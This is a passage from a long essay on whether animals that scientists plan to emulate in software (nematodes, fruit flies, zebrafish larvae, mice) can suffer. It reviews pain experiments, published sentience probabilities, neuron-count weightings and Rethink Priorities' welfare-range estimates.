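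This is the kind of avoidance that Irvine's argument favours, since the flies avoided a place and not just a smell, but 30 seconds is a short time. Activating heat sensors in the antennae, which flies use to find a comfortable temperature, produced even stronger avoidance, so the test measures what flies dislike and may not single out pain. The result still matters for emulation because models of the fly's brain alone leave out the nerve cord, where this pathway begins, while a model based on the new map of the whole central nervous system could include it.

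Two publications from November 2025 cover a wider range of behaviour. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) review work on emotion, attention, prediction and sleep. They find relevant evidence in each area but say there is still no formal certainty. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* describes one of their examples, in which flies deprived of mating seek out alcohol even though it shortens their lives.

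Sceptics can accept all of these results and still doubt that worms and flies are sentient. Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) argue in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* that, however an animal behaves, it feels a stimulus only if its brain has specialised circuits for predicting its own processing of that stimulus.

Birch thinks several lines of evidence are enough to make bees and fruit flies sentience candidates. He extends the label to all adult insects because they share the central complex, but calls this a delicate judgement. He suggests that a more cautious panel might include only bees and fruit flies. The fruit fly, which researchers want to emulate, would qualify in either case.

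### Published probabilities

Few researchers have put numbers on these judgements. Duffy's medians, given above, were about 0.33 for fruit flies and 0.004 for *C. elegans*. According to a reader's comment on the summary by Barrett and colleagues, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's earlier report gave two estimates of the probability that fruit flies are conscious, 10 per cent and 25 per cent, and the higher was closer to his own view. His estimates for sentience should be no higher than these, because a conscious animal might lack good and bad feelings.

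The estimates differ partly because people treat missing evidence differently. Duffy counted unstudied behaviours as absent, while Gibbons and colleagues left them as unknown. But differences between theories of consciousness probably matter more. Theories centred on the midbrain tend to favour sentience in insects, and those centred on the cortex tend to count against it. Birch told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he gives no theory more than a 50 per cent chance of being right.

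If a fly has a 75 per cent chance of being sentient on the midbrain theories and 5 per cent on all others, someone who gives the midbrain theories a 40 per cent chance of being right gets a total of 33 per cent (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.05). Someone who gives them only 10 per cent gets 12 per cent. These two people could agree about every experiment on flies, so more experiments of the same kind might do little to bring their estimates together.

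The worm's probability is low on most theories, though someone who accepted Andrews's presumption as a serious possibility would raise it.

### From worm to fly

By Duffy's figures, the step from worm to fly multiplies the probability of sentience more than any later step can. The median rises about 82-fold and the mean nearly sevenfold. Even if mice were certain to be sentient, their probability would be only three times the fly's median, or a little over twice its mean.

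The median rises by about 33 percentage points from worm to fly, enough to turn a remote risk into a substantial one, and by roughly another 60 from fly to mammal. If flies and mice suffered with equal intensity, moving from flies to mice would therefore add more expected suffering per run than moving from worms to flies. The difference would be larger if mice can suffer more intensely than flies.

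The risk of suffering at the worm stage is not negligible either. By Duffy's mean estimates, about seven worm runs would involve the same expected suffering as one fly run if worms and flies could suffer equally intensely and their emulations were equally likely to share their sentience.

Under Birch's categories, a team emulating worms could reasonably begin by helping to fund research into whether worms are sentient. A team emulating flies would have to consider what precautions the risk calls for, even if it had just finished a worm emulation without taking any.

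## Larval zebrafish and the dispute over fish pain

The first vertebrate that anyone emulates will probably be a zebrafish larva a few days old, because its brain is small and microscopes can film nearly all of it through the larva's transparent body. Researchers usually hold the larva's head still while they film, which makes it hard to study escape. *Current Methods to Investigate Nociception and Pain in Zebrafish* (Ohnesorge, Heinl and Lewejohann, 2021) describes a method that lets the larva swim freely. Its neurons are engineered to produce a protein that turns from green to red under a burst of ultraviolet light, but only in neurons that are active at that moment. Researchers can then find the red neurons under a microscope. An emulation team could use such snapshots to check whether its model responds to heat with the same neurons as a real larva.

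Whether the model could suffer depends partly on whether fish can. Most of the argument about this concerns adults.

### The case that pain needs a cortex

In *The Neurobehavioral Nature of Fishes and the Question of Awareness and Pain* (2002), Rose argued that pain and fear depend on parts of the cerebral cortex that fish don't have. He accepted that fish have strong stress responses to harm but thought these were unconscious.

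*Can fish really feel pain?* (Rose, Arlinghaus and colleagues, 2014) draws on experiments with rats that had lost all of the brain above the midbrain. These rats struggle against a feeding tube, and when given an injection they cry out, try to bite the syringe and lick the spot. If they feel nothing, even complex and well-aimed reactions to injury are poor evidence of pain. On this view, learning is poor evidence too, because mammals without a cortex and fish without a forebrain can still learn to avoid harm.

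Rose and colleagues also point out that C fibres, which make up most nociceptors in mammals and cause excruciating pain in humans, are rare in bony fish. Bony fish have more of the faster A-delta fibres, which the reviewers think trigger a quick escape and signal injury less intensely. But A-delta fibres carry sharp pain in humans, so the scarcity of C fibres is better evidence that fish pain is limited than that it doesn't exist.

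Key (2014), in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, argues that a vertebrate brain can feel only if it has separate areas for different senses, with maps of the body or surroundings. It must also have layers of cells, small columns of neurons running through the layers, and strong connections within and between areas. The fish pallium, the part of the forebrain most like a cortex, has no layers and seems to process sensory information diffusely. Birds also lack a layered cortex, but Key accepts that they probably have feelings, because groups of cells in their forebrains work like layers and columns.

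He adds that fish without a forebrain still flee from nets and escape electric shocks as quickly as other fish, though they are slower to learn that a light predicts the shock. Fish that lose all or part of the tail fin can keep swimming against a current, whereas an animal in pain might be expected to rest the injury.

### Fish that seek a painkiller

Much of the evidence on the other side comes from the biologist Lynne Sneddon. In 2003 she and her colleagues injected bee venom or dilute acetic acid into the lips of rainbow trout. The trout breathed faster, rubbed their lips against the tank and took about three hours to start eating again, roughly twice as long as trout injected with salt water. Trout normally avoid unfamiliar objects, but the injured ones did so less, as if distracted. Morphine reduced these effects.

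In *A Novel Behavioral Fish Model of Nociception for Testing Analgesics*, Correia, Cunha and colleagues (2011) obtained similar results with adult zebrafish. Stronger acid changed the fish's activity more, and larger doses of morphine reduced the change. Naloxone, which blocks opioids, stopped the morphine from working. E. Don Stevens co-wrote both this study and the review by Rose and colleagues, so some sceptics accept that painkillers work on fish but dispute what this means.

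In Sneddon's most demanding test, zebrafish could choose between a bare chamber and one with gravel, plants and a view of other fish. They preferred the furnished chamber, even after an injection of acid. She then dissolved a painkiller in the bare chamber's water. The fish injected with acid now spent more time there, while those injected with salt water stayed in the furnished chamber.

This is harder to explain as a reflex than lip-rubbing is, because the fish gave up something they valued to get relief. It also meets a criterion that worms have not met, seeking a painkiller when injured. A sceptic could reply that a fish might learn to stay wherever its nociceptors stop firing without feeling anything. The drug might also have made fish too sluggish to leave once they wandered in, although it should have had the same effect on uninjured fish that entered.

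Rose and colleagues object that other researchers could not reproduce many of the findings on fish pain, and that fish often feed and behave normally soon after surgery. Key objects to the morphine results because nobody knows where the drug acts in fish. It might simply block signals in the spinal cord. In rats, morphine reduces the response to an irritant only while the forebrain and brainstem remain connected. Testing this in fish would show whether their forebrain plays any part in the effect.

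### Whether the midbrain is enough

The argument from brain-damaged rats assumes that the rats feel nothing. But the surgery leaves the midbrain in place, and Merker's theory, which Barron and Klein applied to insects, locates the basic structures for experience there. If Merker is right, a rat that struggles and cries out may well be in pain. So Rose and colleagues can't use these rats as evidence against the midbrain theory without assuming that it is false.

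Key also takes the fact that morphine doesn't calm the rats as evidence that they feel nothing. But the operation may have cut the pathway through which morphine relieves pain without stopping the pain itself.

The two sides also disagree about people with little or no working cortex. Merker described children born with almost no cortex who smile, cry and seem to have preferences. Rose and colleagues regard even organised reactions as unconscious in people without a working cortex. Birch told 80,000 Hours that midbrain mechanisms often keep working in patients who have lost large parts of the cortex. He criticised a medical task force for declaring in 1994, when the science of consciousness barely existed, that patients in a vegetative state could not feel pain.

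The optic tectum, part of the fish midbrain, has some of the features on Key's list, such as layers and a map of the animal's surroundings. Key argues that it lacks the long-range loops that consciousness requires, and that fish without a tectum can still be startled. The second point is weak evidence about where feelings arise, because the startle response is a reflex.

Key restated his position in *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016), which drew more than 40 replies. Striedter (2016), in *Lack of neocortex does not imply fish cannot feel pain*, was puzzled that scientists could reach opposite conclusions from essentially the same data, and suspected that some had strong beliefs beforehand. Derbyshire (2016), in *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain*, sided with Key but conceded that circuits below the cortex might give fish an immediate, raw kind of pain. He thought the cortex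 was clearly necessary only for pain that the animal explicitly knows it has. Raw pain is enough for suffering, since a newborn baby can suffer even though it presumably has no explicit knowledge of its pain.

Some recent authors treat the question as settled. Rocha, Félix and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Zebrafish (Danio rerio) Welfare Using Immersion Analgesics*, write that experiments have confirmed that fish can experience pain. *Experience of Pain and Fear in Fish from the Neurocognitive Perspective* (2025) also argues that fish experience pain, citing their extensive network of nociceptors and how their neural pathways are organised. Sceptics already accept that fish have nociceptors, so this argument is unlikely to persuade them. Birch finds the evidence for sentience in fish strong, but he dislikes the label "sentience denier" for people who doubt it because he thinks the uncertainty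 is real.

The cortex theory could be right, but Key's list mostly describes how mammals feel pain, and by making an exception for birds he concedes that a differently built brain can do the same job. Adult fish seem somewhat more likely to be sentient than flies, because fish have a vertebrate midbrain, while insects have only structures that appear to work like one.

### What five-day-old larvae do

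Birch proposes that all adult vertebrates are sentience candidates, but an emulation would copy a larva. He wants further research to focus on younger animals.

The largest experiments come from Sneddon's group at Liverpool. Lopez-Luna, Al-Jubouri and colleagues (2017), in *Reduction in activity by noxious chemical stimulation*, put five-day-old larvae in separate wells and filmed them for ten minutes before and after adding acid to the water. They used 450 larvae for each treatment. Acetic acid at 0.1 or 0.25 per cent made the larvae less active. At 0.01 per cent it made them more active, as did citric acid at all three strengths tested. Acidity alone can't explain these differences, because the strongest acetic acid and the weakest citric acid had the same pH but opposite effects.

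The researchers then gave larvae a painkiller half an hour before exposing them to 0.1 per cent acetic acid. High doses of aspirin, lidocaine and morphine prevented the fall in activity. Low doses of aspirin and lidocaine did not, and neither dose of flunixin, an anti-inflammatory drug, worked. Lopez-Luna and colleagues report in *Impact of analgesic drugs on the behavioural responses of larval zebrafish* (2017) that a minute in water at 40°C also made larvae less active, and that lidocaine and morphine reduced the effect.

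These results show that the larvae detect harm and that painkillers interfere with the response. They show little more, because a larva may slow down for many reasons. The more concentrated solutions were acidic enough to kill larvae within a few hours. Rocha and colleagues found only six studies of painkillers dissolved in the water that met their standards, five of them on five-day-old larvae. They also noted that harm can raise or lower swimming speed, so speed is a poor sign of pain.

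Stress can suppress pain in mammals and adult fish, so Lopez-Luna and colleagues, in *Impact of stress, fear and anxiety on the nociceptive responses* (2017), looked for the same effect in larvae. They drained the water from the larvae's wells for a minute, or added a substance that fish release when injured, which alarms other fish. Either treatment alone made the larvae less active, as did acid alone. But larvae that received either treatment before acid behaved normally. The researchers concluded that stress had suppressed the response to acid. That would not explain why the slowing caused by stress also disappeared, so the result is hard to interpret.

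Choice experiments provide better evidence. Curtright, Rosser and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling Nociception in Zebrafish*, put each five-day-old larva in a small arena with half the floor at 28.5°C, the temperature it was raised at, and the other half hotter or colder. The larvae avoided the other half when it was warmer than 30.5°C or cooler than 24.5°C. After a dose of mustard oil, which inflames tissue, they avoided warmth more strongly and preferred 24.5°C to their usual temperature. Their normal preference returned within an hour of the oil being washed off.

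Buprenorphine, an opioid painkiller, removed the larvae's aversion to mild heat and cold without slowing their swimming, so they were not just too drowsy to move away. It also reduced the stronger aversion to heat that mustard oil caused, and naloxone reversed this reduction. Curtright and colleagues think choosing between temperatures probably involves the brain, while a simple escape movement may need only the spinal cord.

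Esancy, Conceicao and colleagues (2023), in *A novel small molecule, AS1, reverses the negative hedonic valence*, used a similar arena to screen 3,752 compounds. One, which they named AS1, made larvae seek out heat they normally avoid. At high doses, larvae preferred water at 37.5°C, which is hot enough to kill them. The hotter the water, the more strongly untreated larvae avoided it and treated larvae were attracted to it. AS1 also drew larvae towards mustard oil and darkness, which they normally avoid, but was not rewarding by itself. It worked through dopamine receptors.

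The treated larvae could evidently still tell how hot the water was, but their brains treated the heat as something to approach. Larvae therefore seem to have one process that detects heat and another, which depends on dopamine, that makes it good or bad. An emulation that includes only wiring and spikes might flee from heat and still lack whatever makes heat bad for a real larva. But a brain could rank temperatures without feeling anything, so the experiment can't settle whether the larvae suffer.

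The table compares this evidence with the evidence on adults.

| Evidence | Adult fish | Larvae about five days old |
|---|---|---|
| Painkillers reduce the response to acid or heat | Yes | Yes |
| Avoiding a harmful place | Yes | Yes |
| Neglecting food and unfamiliar objects after an injury | Yes, in trout | Not shown |
| Giving up a preferred place for a painkiller | Yes, in zebrafish | Not shown |
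| Learning to avoid or end harm | Yes | Simple forms, at about a week old |

In 2017 Lopez-Luna and colleagues wrote that they still needed three kinds of evidence to say whether larvae deserve protection: how the brain processes harm, whether harm changes what the animal wants later, and whether the animal learns to avoid it. Researchers have since found some evidence about how the brain processes harm. Ohnesorge and colleagues report that harmful chemicals activate certain neurons in the hypothalamus, and that activating these neurons alone produces defensive movements. Evidence of learning came in 2020, when Qian Lin and colleagues trained larvae to turn in a particular direction to switch off heat. The largest remaining gap is evidence of lasting changes in motivation, the kind of evidence that makes Sneddon's two-chamber experiment in adults persuasive.

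### The five-day line in law

European Union and British laws on animal experiments protect fish larvae once they can feed independently. Regulators set this point at five days after fertilisation for zebrafish kept at the usual laboratory temperature. The timing is slightly less definite in practice, since Lopez-Luna and colleagues say in one paper that independent feeding begins after five days and in another that it begins at six. They killed leftover larvae before the sixth day.

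The line is based on how the larva gets its food. A younger larva lives on yolk, but an older one must hunt, which means judging what to approach and avoid. Feelings might help with such judgements, so the line has some connection with sentience, but the connection is weak because the experiments on heat show that larvae at the threshold already make similar judgements. Nobody has shown that the capacity to suffer appears when the yolk runs out.

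The rule also creates an incentive to use larvae in pain research. Lopez-Luna and colleagues recommend replacing adults with five-day-old larvae because the larvae respond in similar ways and the law doesn't protect them. But that similarity weakens the case for leaving larvae unprotected. The researchers recognise this problem and ask for more evidence.

Both laws apply only to living animals. A European laboratory would need permission to experiment on a week-old larva, but neither law would limit how often it emulated that larva or what it did to the emulation. Neither law covers fruit flies, even living ones. A laboratory that moved from flies to fish would therefore face new rules only when it collected data from living fish.

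### What a fish stage would add

Emulating a larva may carry no more risk than emulating a fly, because larvae are immature. The person in the earlier example gives midbrain theories a 40 per cent chance of being right and arrives at a 33 per cent chance that flies are sentient. Suppose this person thinks an adult fish has a 90 per cent chance of being sentient if those theories are right and a 10 per cent chance if any other theory is. For a five-day-old larva, the figures are 60 and 5 per cent. Overall, the adult fish then has a 42 per cent chance of being sentient and the larva 27 per cent, which is lower than the fly's 33 per cent. Someone who thought immaturity made no difference would give the larva 42 per cent as well.

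Emulation may further narrow the gap between our confidence that fish can feel and our confidence that flies can, because the case for flies relies more on computation, which software can copy. Part of the extra confidence in fish comes from views on which only living tissue can feel, and this part shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the chance that an emulated fish can feel.

If larvae and flies can suffer equally intensely, and a laboratory runs the same number of equally long and equally painful emulations of each, a larva stage adds about four-fifths as much expected suffering as the fly stage (27 ÷ 33). To justify that addition, the larva stage would have to reduce the number of mouse runs. Using the earlier figure of 0.95 for mice, if a larva can suffer a hundredth as intensely as a mouse, avoiding one mouse run would offset about 350 larva runs. If a larva can suffer a tenth as intensely,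 it would offset about 35.

Researchers could learn things about mice from zebrafish larvae that they can't learn from flies. Zebrafish and mice share a basic brain plan, including a midbrain, hypothalamus, cerebellum and spinal cord. They also use the same main chemical signals in similar ways. Glutamate, for example, mostly excites neurons in vertebrate brains, while in Shiu's fly model it is inhibitory. Esancy and colleagues list larval counterparts of several regions that help mammals to sort good from bad, such as the amygdala and striatum. Modellers who learned to reproduce dopamine's effects in a larva would be better prepared to model a mouse than those who had worked only on flies.

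Mouse modellers could also use the larva to test their methods. They will have to infer how most mouse neurons behave from their structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem. In a larva, unlike in a mouse, they could compare such inferences about vertebrate neurons with recordings from most of the same brain.

A working larva emulation could help with the dispute over fish pain. Researchers could disconnect its forebrain and see whether simulated morphine still reduced its response to heat, which would be difficult to do cleanly in a living larva. The result would show where the drug acts, but not whether the larva feels anything. If the emulation can feel pain, the experiment could cause it. Work on larvae could not prepare modellers for the mouse's layered cortex, because fish don't have one.

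## Neuron counts as a measure of capacity to suffer

The usual order for emulation is worm, fly, fish, then mouse. Anyone who hopes this order will limit suffering assumes that the capacity to suffer increases from each animal to the next. The animals seem to be ordered by complexity, but their ranking depends on what "complexity" means. By neuron count, the zebrafish larva, with about 100,000, comes before the adult fly, with 140,000. An adult zebrafish has 8 million to 13 million brain cells, so the place of fish in the order depends on their age.

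Counting behaviours gives odder results. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, cites a tally in which bottlenose dolphins have 123 distinct behaviours, honeybee workers 59, De Brazza's monkeys 44 and moose 22. Such tallies depend on how finely an observer divides behaviour, but a fair count seems unlikely to put a moose hundreds of times above a bee.

Neurons are the most popular measure of the capacity to suffer because people can count them. In a draft of *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested weighting animals' interests by neuron count as a very rough heuristic. *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight* (Shriver, 2022), a report for Rethink Priorities, found surprisingly few arguments for this practice.

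### Why more neurons might mean more suffering

Robert Wiblin, whom Tomasik quotes, compares a mouse with a hypothetical "Mouse+" that has the same brain plus a lot of extra machinery. Mouse+ can do everything the mouse can and more, so perhaps its mind should count for more. This argument is reasonable up to a point, but the extra machinery might recognise faces or control a longer tail, and have nothing to do with pain.

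The philosopher Peter Vallentyne argues that humans presumably have a greater capacity for pain and pleasure than mice because they have more of the relevant neurons. The brain areas that produce pleasure take up about a cubic centimetre in humans and a cubic millimetre in rodents, a thousandfold difference that roughly matches the difference in total neurons.

A large brain might also contain more than one thing that can suffer. If some groups of neurons inside a mouse's brain have feelings of their own, a painful run of an emulated mouse could involve hundreds of sufferers, even if the mouse as a whole feels only one pain. Rethink Priorities advises against acting on this idea. On standard versions of functionalism, a group of neurons within a larger brain is unlikely to have the right relations to the senses, other mental states and behaviour. Supporters reply that even a small chance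 of so many sufferers should dominate the calculation. Shriver answers that other unlikely ideas may carry just as much weight in the opposite direction.

Even if the idea were true, an injury would not hurt every part. Tomasik imagines a human brain made of a million parts, each the size of an insect's brain, with a tenth of them in a bad state at any moment. A punch in the face might raise that to a fifth, which would add 100,000 suffering parts rather than a million, because most of the brain is unaffected.

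Size could also mean the physical size of whatever runs the mind, which matters for emulation. Bostrom imagined sliding an insulator down the middle of every wire in a computer that is running a mind, which leaves two computers with current flowing through each as before. He thinks this creates a second mind, because either half could now behave differently from the other. If the insulator added no experience, the original must have had twice as much as each half, and thick wires must produce more experience than thin ones. Bostrom's answer seems right, since otherwise an emulated fly would suffer more on a wasteful chip than on an efficient one.

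### Shriver's objections

Shriver begins with single neurons. A cell that relays damage signals could do the same job in a circuit for pleasure, or in one that produces no feeling. Nothing in the cell makes it more likely to contribute to suffering, so adding a neuron doesn't by itself add capacity to suffer.

Shriver gives a counterexample to the alternative view that neurons increase the whole system's capacity to suffer. In a small network, one neuron connects directly to another. Shriver replaces that connection with a chain of five neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network now has 62.5 per cent more neurons but gives the same output as before for every input. It is implausible that it can suffer 62.5 per cent more, and no experiment on its behaviour could show that it can.

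Extra neurons are weaker evidence of extra processing power in an emulation than in a real brain. Real brains contain few useless neurons, because neurons take a lot of energy to keep alive and developing brains prune the useless ones. Shriver therefore accepts that extra neurons tend to add some processing power. An emulation prunes neurons only if somebody programs it to, and a programmer could easily double an emulated fly's neuron count without changing the fly's behavior.

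Many of the extra neurons in large brains also seem to have little to do with suffering. Larger bodies need more neurons for sensation and movement. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, but most of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. In humans, the cerebellum holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

Brain scans of people don't show a simple link between neurons and pain either. One laboratory found that people with a thicker cortex in certain areas were more sensitive to heat and cold, but people with chronic pain often have less tissue in the regions associated with pain. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues trained software to detect physical pain from brain scans with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The software had to use areas that became less active as well as those that became more active. This is good evidence that the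 pattern of activity matters, but weaker evidence about flies and mice, because the differences between human brains are tiny compared with the 500-fold gap between those two animals.

The dispute is partly about whether extra processing makes the best and worst experiences more extreme. A larger brain can probably distinguish more grades of good and bad. The philosopher Henry Shevlin has described two ways this might work. The new grades might fit between the old extremes, like millimetre marks added to a centimetre ruler, in which case the worst pain is no worse than before. Or they might extend the scale, making the worst pain worse. Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer either account, and the neuron counts are equally compatible with both.

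### The view from inside a small brain

Tomasik has a different worry about counting neurons, which he illustrates with a man and a snail. Harry is exercising when 500 neurons signal pain in his knee. The number falls to 50, and since his brain is also producing 500 signals of enjoyment, he barely notices the pain and carries on. Sam the snail is approaching a mate, with five signals of enjoyment, when a shock produces 50 signals of pain. Sam recoils at once, because the same number of pain signals that Harry barely noticed overwhelms everything else in the snail's nervous system.

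Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author, replied that if someone turned all of Harry's pleasures and pains down to a tenth of their strength, he would still make choices but would remember his earlier experiences as stronger. So absolute as well as relative strength matters. Tomasik answered that the snail would report the same thing if its signals were turned down. Neither point shows how the snail's strongest signal compares with Harry's, which we would need to know to compare the species.

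Judging pain only by its share of an animal's signals has absurd implications. Computer processors contain a branch predictor, a circuit that guesses which instruction will come next. If this circuit counts as a tiny agent with one goal, every wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it, yet hardly anyone would compare that to a zebra being eaten alive. Tomasik remains undecided between weighting minds by size and treating them all equally, and thinks the answer is partly a moral choice.

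Evolution offers some support for the view that animals have an equal capacity to suffer. Visak, as reported by Shriver, suggests that how good or bad an experience feels reflects how much it helps or threatens the animal's fitness, compared with the alternatives. Being eaten is as bad for a beetle's fitness as for a human's, so the worst pain might be equally bad for both. But natural selection only requires the beetle to rank its options correctly, and weak feelings could produce the same ranking as strong ones.

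### What each weighting implies

Most proposals for weighting by neurons raise the ratio of two animals' neuron counts to some power:

capacity relative to a mouse = (animal's neurons ÷ mouse's neurons)^α

If the exponent α is 1, the weighting is linear, and a fly's capacity to suffer is 140,000 ÷ 70,000,000, or 0.002 of a mouse's. If α is 0.5, the ratio of their capacities is the square root of the ratio of their neuron counts. If α is 0, every animal has the same capacity. Tomasik suggests 0.4 as a rough compromise because he feels that a human matters at most 100 times as much as a cockroach. A human has about 100,000 times as many neurons, and 100,000 to the power of 0.4 is 100. Logarithmic weighting instead divides the logarithm of one animal's neuron count by the logarithm of the other's.

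| Weighting | Worm | Zebrafish larva | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.000004 | 0.0014 | 0.002 | 1 | 1,230 |
| Square root | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 1 | 35 |
| Power of 0.4 | 0.007 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 1 | 17 |
| Logarithmic | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the earlier probabilities of sentience, one avoided mouse run offsets about 1,580 fly runs under linear weighting, 71 under the square root, 38 under Tomasik's power and 5 under the logarithm. The fish larva stays slightly below the fly in every row except the last, so a project that took neuron counts seriously would emulate the larva first.

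Logarithmic weighting is the hardest of these to defend, because its results depend on the unit used to count neurons. Counting in thousands, for example, would lower the fly's share from 0.66 to 0.44. The other rows don't have this problem, but nobody has a strong reason to choose one power over another.

Counting synapses instead of neurons would widen the gap between fly and mouse. Shiu's fly model has about 390 synapses per neuron, and the block of mouse cortex that the MICrONS consortium mapped has about 4,400. If the whole mouse brain had as many synapses per neuron as that block, the fly's linear share would fall from 0.002 to about 0.0002. The true share is probably higher, since the mouse's cerebellum has many small neurons with few synapses.

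Small brains may also do more with each neuron. Shriver quotes the biologist Lars Chittka, who says that small brains tend to have a higher metabolic rate per gram and so can compute more for their size. Much of the extra tissue in large brains repeats the same circuits, which adds precision and storage. Both points favour a power below 1 and suggest that the linear figure for the fly is too low.

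### Welfare ranges

The main alternative is to look at what animals can do. Rethink Priorities took this approach between 2021 and 2022 in a project, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, to compare the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species with that of humans. Since nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, his team started from theories of what good and bad feelings are for, such as guiding decisions or helping animals learn. They then searched the scientific literature for traits that might indicate a wider welfare range under one of those theories. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* lists more than 90 of these traits, or proxies.

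Reviewers rated how likely each species was to have each trait, from "likely no" to "likely yes". Duffy turned each rating into a range of probabilities, such as 75 to 100 per cent for "likely yes". In each of 10,000 simulations, her program drew a probability from that range and used it to determine whether the animal had the trait. Traits that the team was confident about counted five times as much as others, and traits that nobody had studied counted as absent.

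The program then added up the animal's weighted traits and divided the total by the human total, assuming that humans have every trait. In the simplest model, an animal with a fifth of the human total would score 0.2. Another model cubed the totals first, so the same animal would score 0.008. Duffy combined eight such models with a ninth based on neuron counts alone, treating all nine as equally likely to be right, and multiplied the result by the probability that the animal is sentient.

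| Animal | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

A human's range is 1, and the zeros are rounded. There are no figures for fruit flies, zebrafish or mice, so an emulation project would have to use the figures for black soldier flies, carp and pigs instead.

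A pig's welfare range might be slightly wider than a human's or only half a per cent of it. That low figure comes almost entirely from the neuron-count model. Without that model, the 5th percentile for pigs rises to 0.199, while the median hardly changes. The choice of whether to count neurons therefore adds more uncertainty about pigs than all the doubts about their abilities combined.

Expected suffering depends on the means, which Duffy gives as 0.484 for pigs and 0.044 for black soldier flies. If the runs were otherwise alike, avoiding one pig run would offset about 11 fly runs. By comparison, avoiding one mouse run would offset about 1,580 fly runs under linear neuron weighting.

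Rethink Priorities trusts rough orders of magnitude more than the medians. It is 60 per cent confident that the invertebrates it studied, if sentient, have welfare ranges within a factor of 100 of those of the other vertebrates. If the same holds for fruit flies and mice, a fly's capacity is probably at least 0.01 of a mouse's. The 0.01 in the earlier examples is therefore at the low end of the range Rethink Priorities considers likely, and the linear figure of 0.002 is below that range.

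### Revisions and criticism

Fischer and his collaborators revised the figures for a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), whose web page describes the results as "tentative, proof-of-concept". The figure for black soldier flies rose more than fivefold, to 0.073. The figure for carp rose from 0.089 to 0.24, while the one for pigs fell from 0.515 to 0.44. On the new figures, avoiding one pig run would offset only about six fly runs. Fischer has said his team now stands behind only what is in the book. The fivefold change in the fly figure within about two years is a good reason not to base a decision on any single figure.

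The project's results for fish have drawn particular doubt. Rethink Priorities finds it implausible that bees have a wider range than salmon, but let the result stand because it had no principled way to correct it. The inputs partly explain the result. Nobody on the team had estimated a starting probability of sentience for carp or salmon, so Duffy used the one for crabs. Researchers have also tested bees on many tasks that no one has tried with salmon, which lowers the salmon's score.

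The opposite complaint is that the figures for small animals are too high, because scientists rarely publish evidence that an animal lacks a trait. Rethink Priorities accepts this and thinks a discount of 25 to 50 per cent might be reasonable, but not one of 90 per cent. It also concedes that scoring traits as present or absent is crude, since an insect that slowly learns to reverse a habit gets the same credit as a mammal that does so at once.

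More fundamentally, the traits may not measure intensity at all. An animal could plan routes, care for its young and learn complicated rules while feeling everything faintly. Counting traits also makes very low scores hard to get. An animal with a tenth of the traits scores 0.1 in the simplest model, even if its worst pain is a thousandth as bad as a human's. The cubed model allows lower scores, but there is no more evidence for cubing the totals than for using them unchanged.

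The book's figures loosely follow neuron counts. Raising each animal's share of human neurons to the power of about 0.19 accounts for 79 per cent of the variation between species. The same formula gives a fly about 0.31 of a mouse's range. This result is tentative because the book's figures include the probability of sentience and cover only a few species. Fischer has also warned against extending the models to animals that are very unlikely to be sentient, such as nematodes, which leaves *C. elegans* without an estimate.

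### Whether simple animals feel pain more strongly

Everything so far assumes that a fly's worst suffering is at most as intense as a mouse's. Shriver mentions the opposite possibility, that intelligence helps reduce suffering. He cites two studies from the 1970s on people who used mental strategies to reduce pain. Someone in a dentist's chair can think about something else and knows the drilling will stop. An animal that can do neither may be aware only of the pain.

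One of Duffy's models incorporates this idea by dividing an animal's score for traits linked to feeling by its score for traits linked to cognition. An animal with rich feelings and little cognition can then have a wider range than a human. The model's results had such a long upper tail that Duffy had to treat them differently from the other models' results.

The argument separates humans from other animals better than it separates mice from flies, because even a mouse can't remind itself that an experiment will end in ten minutes. Intelligence can also make suffering worse, as when a person dreads the dentist for a week. Shriver suggests that a nervous system with too few neurons might not suffer at all, and that suffering might then grow with intelligence until better self-control begins to reduce it. If so, an animal in the middle of the usual order might suffer most, though nobody knows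 where the peak would be.

Flies have simpler ways to dampen their responses to harm. In the experiment by Khuong and colleagues, injured flies became oversensitive to heat after losing nerve cord neurons that normally suppress escape. An emulation that left out such neurons, or made their synapses too weak, could feel more pain than the animal despite having fewer neurons.

### CyberChild

A few old simulations had very few neurons but were organised like much larger brains. In the early 2000s the biophysicist Rodney Cotterill built CyberChild, a simulated infant whose virtual body had a stomach, a bladder and a blood sugar level. It could cry for milk, and it died if its blood sugar fell too low. Cotterill modelled many regions of a mammal's brain and the connections between them, but gave each region only 21 neurons. Even 20 regions would total 420 neurons, not many more than a worm has.

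Cotterill hoped to use CyberChild to study consciousness, and Sandberg has said that it worries him. He contrasts it with Spaun, a University of Waterloo model with 2.5 million neurons that solves problems but barely has a body, and considers CyberChild in a sense more meaningful as an organism. A much larger simulation, by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, had 100 billion neurons, more than a human brain has. There were too many connections to store, so the program generated them at random whenever it needed them.

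Under linear weighting, Izhikevich's model would have a greater capacity to suffer than a person, and CyberChild would have almost none. This seems backwards, because the random connections in Izhikevich's model gave it no way to represent damage, hunger or anything else as bad for it, while CyberChild at least had needs it could fail to meet.

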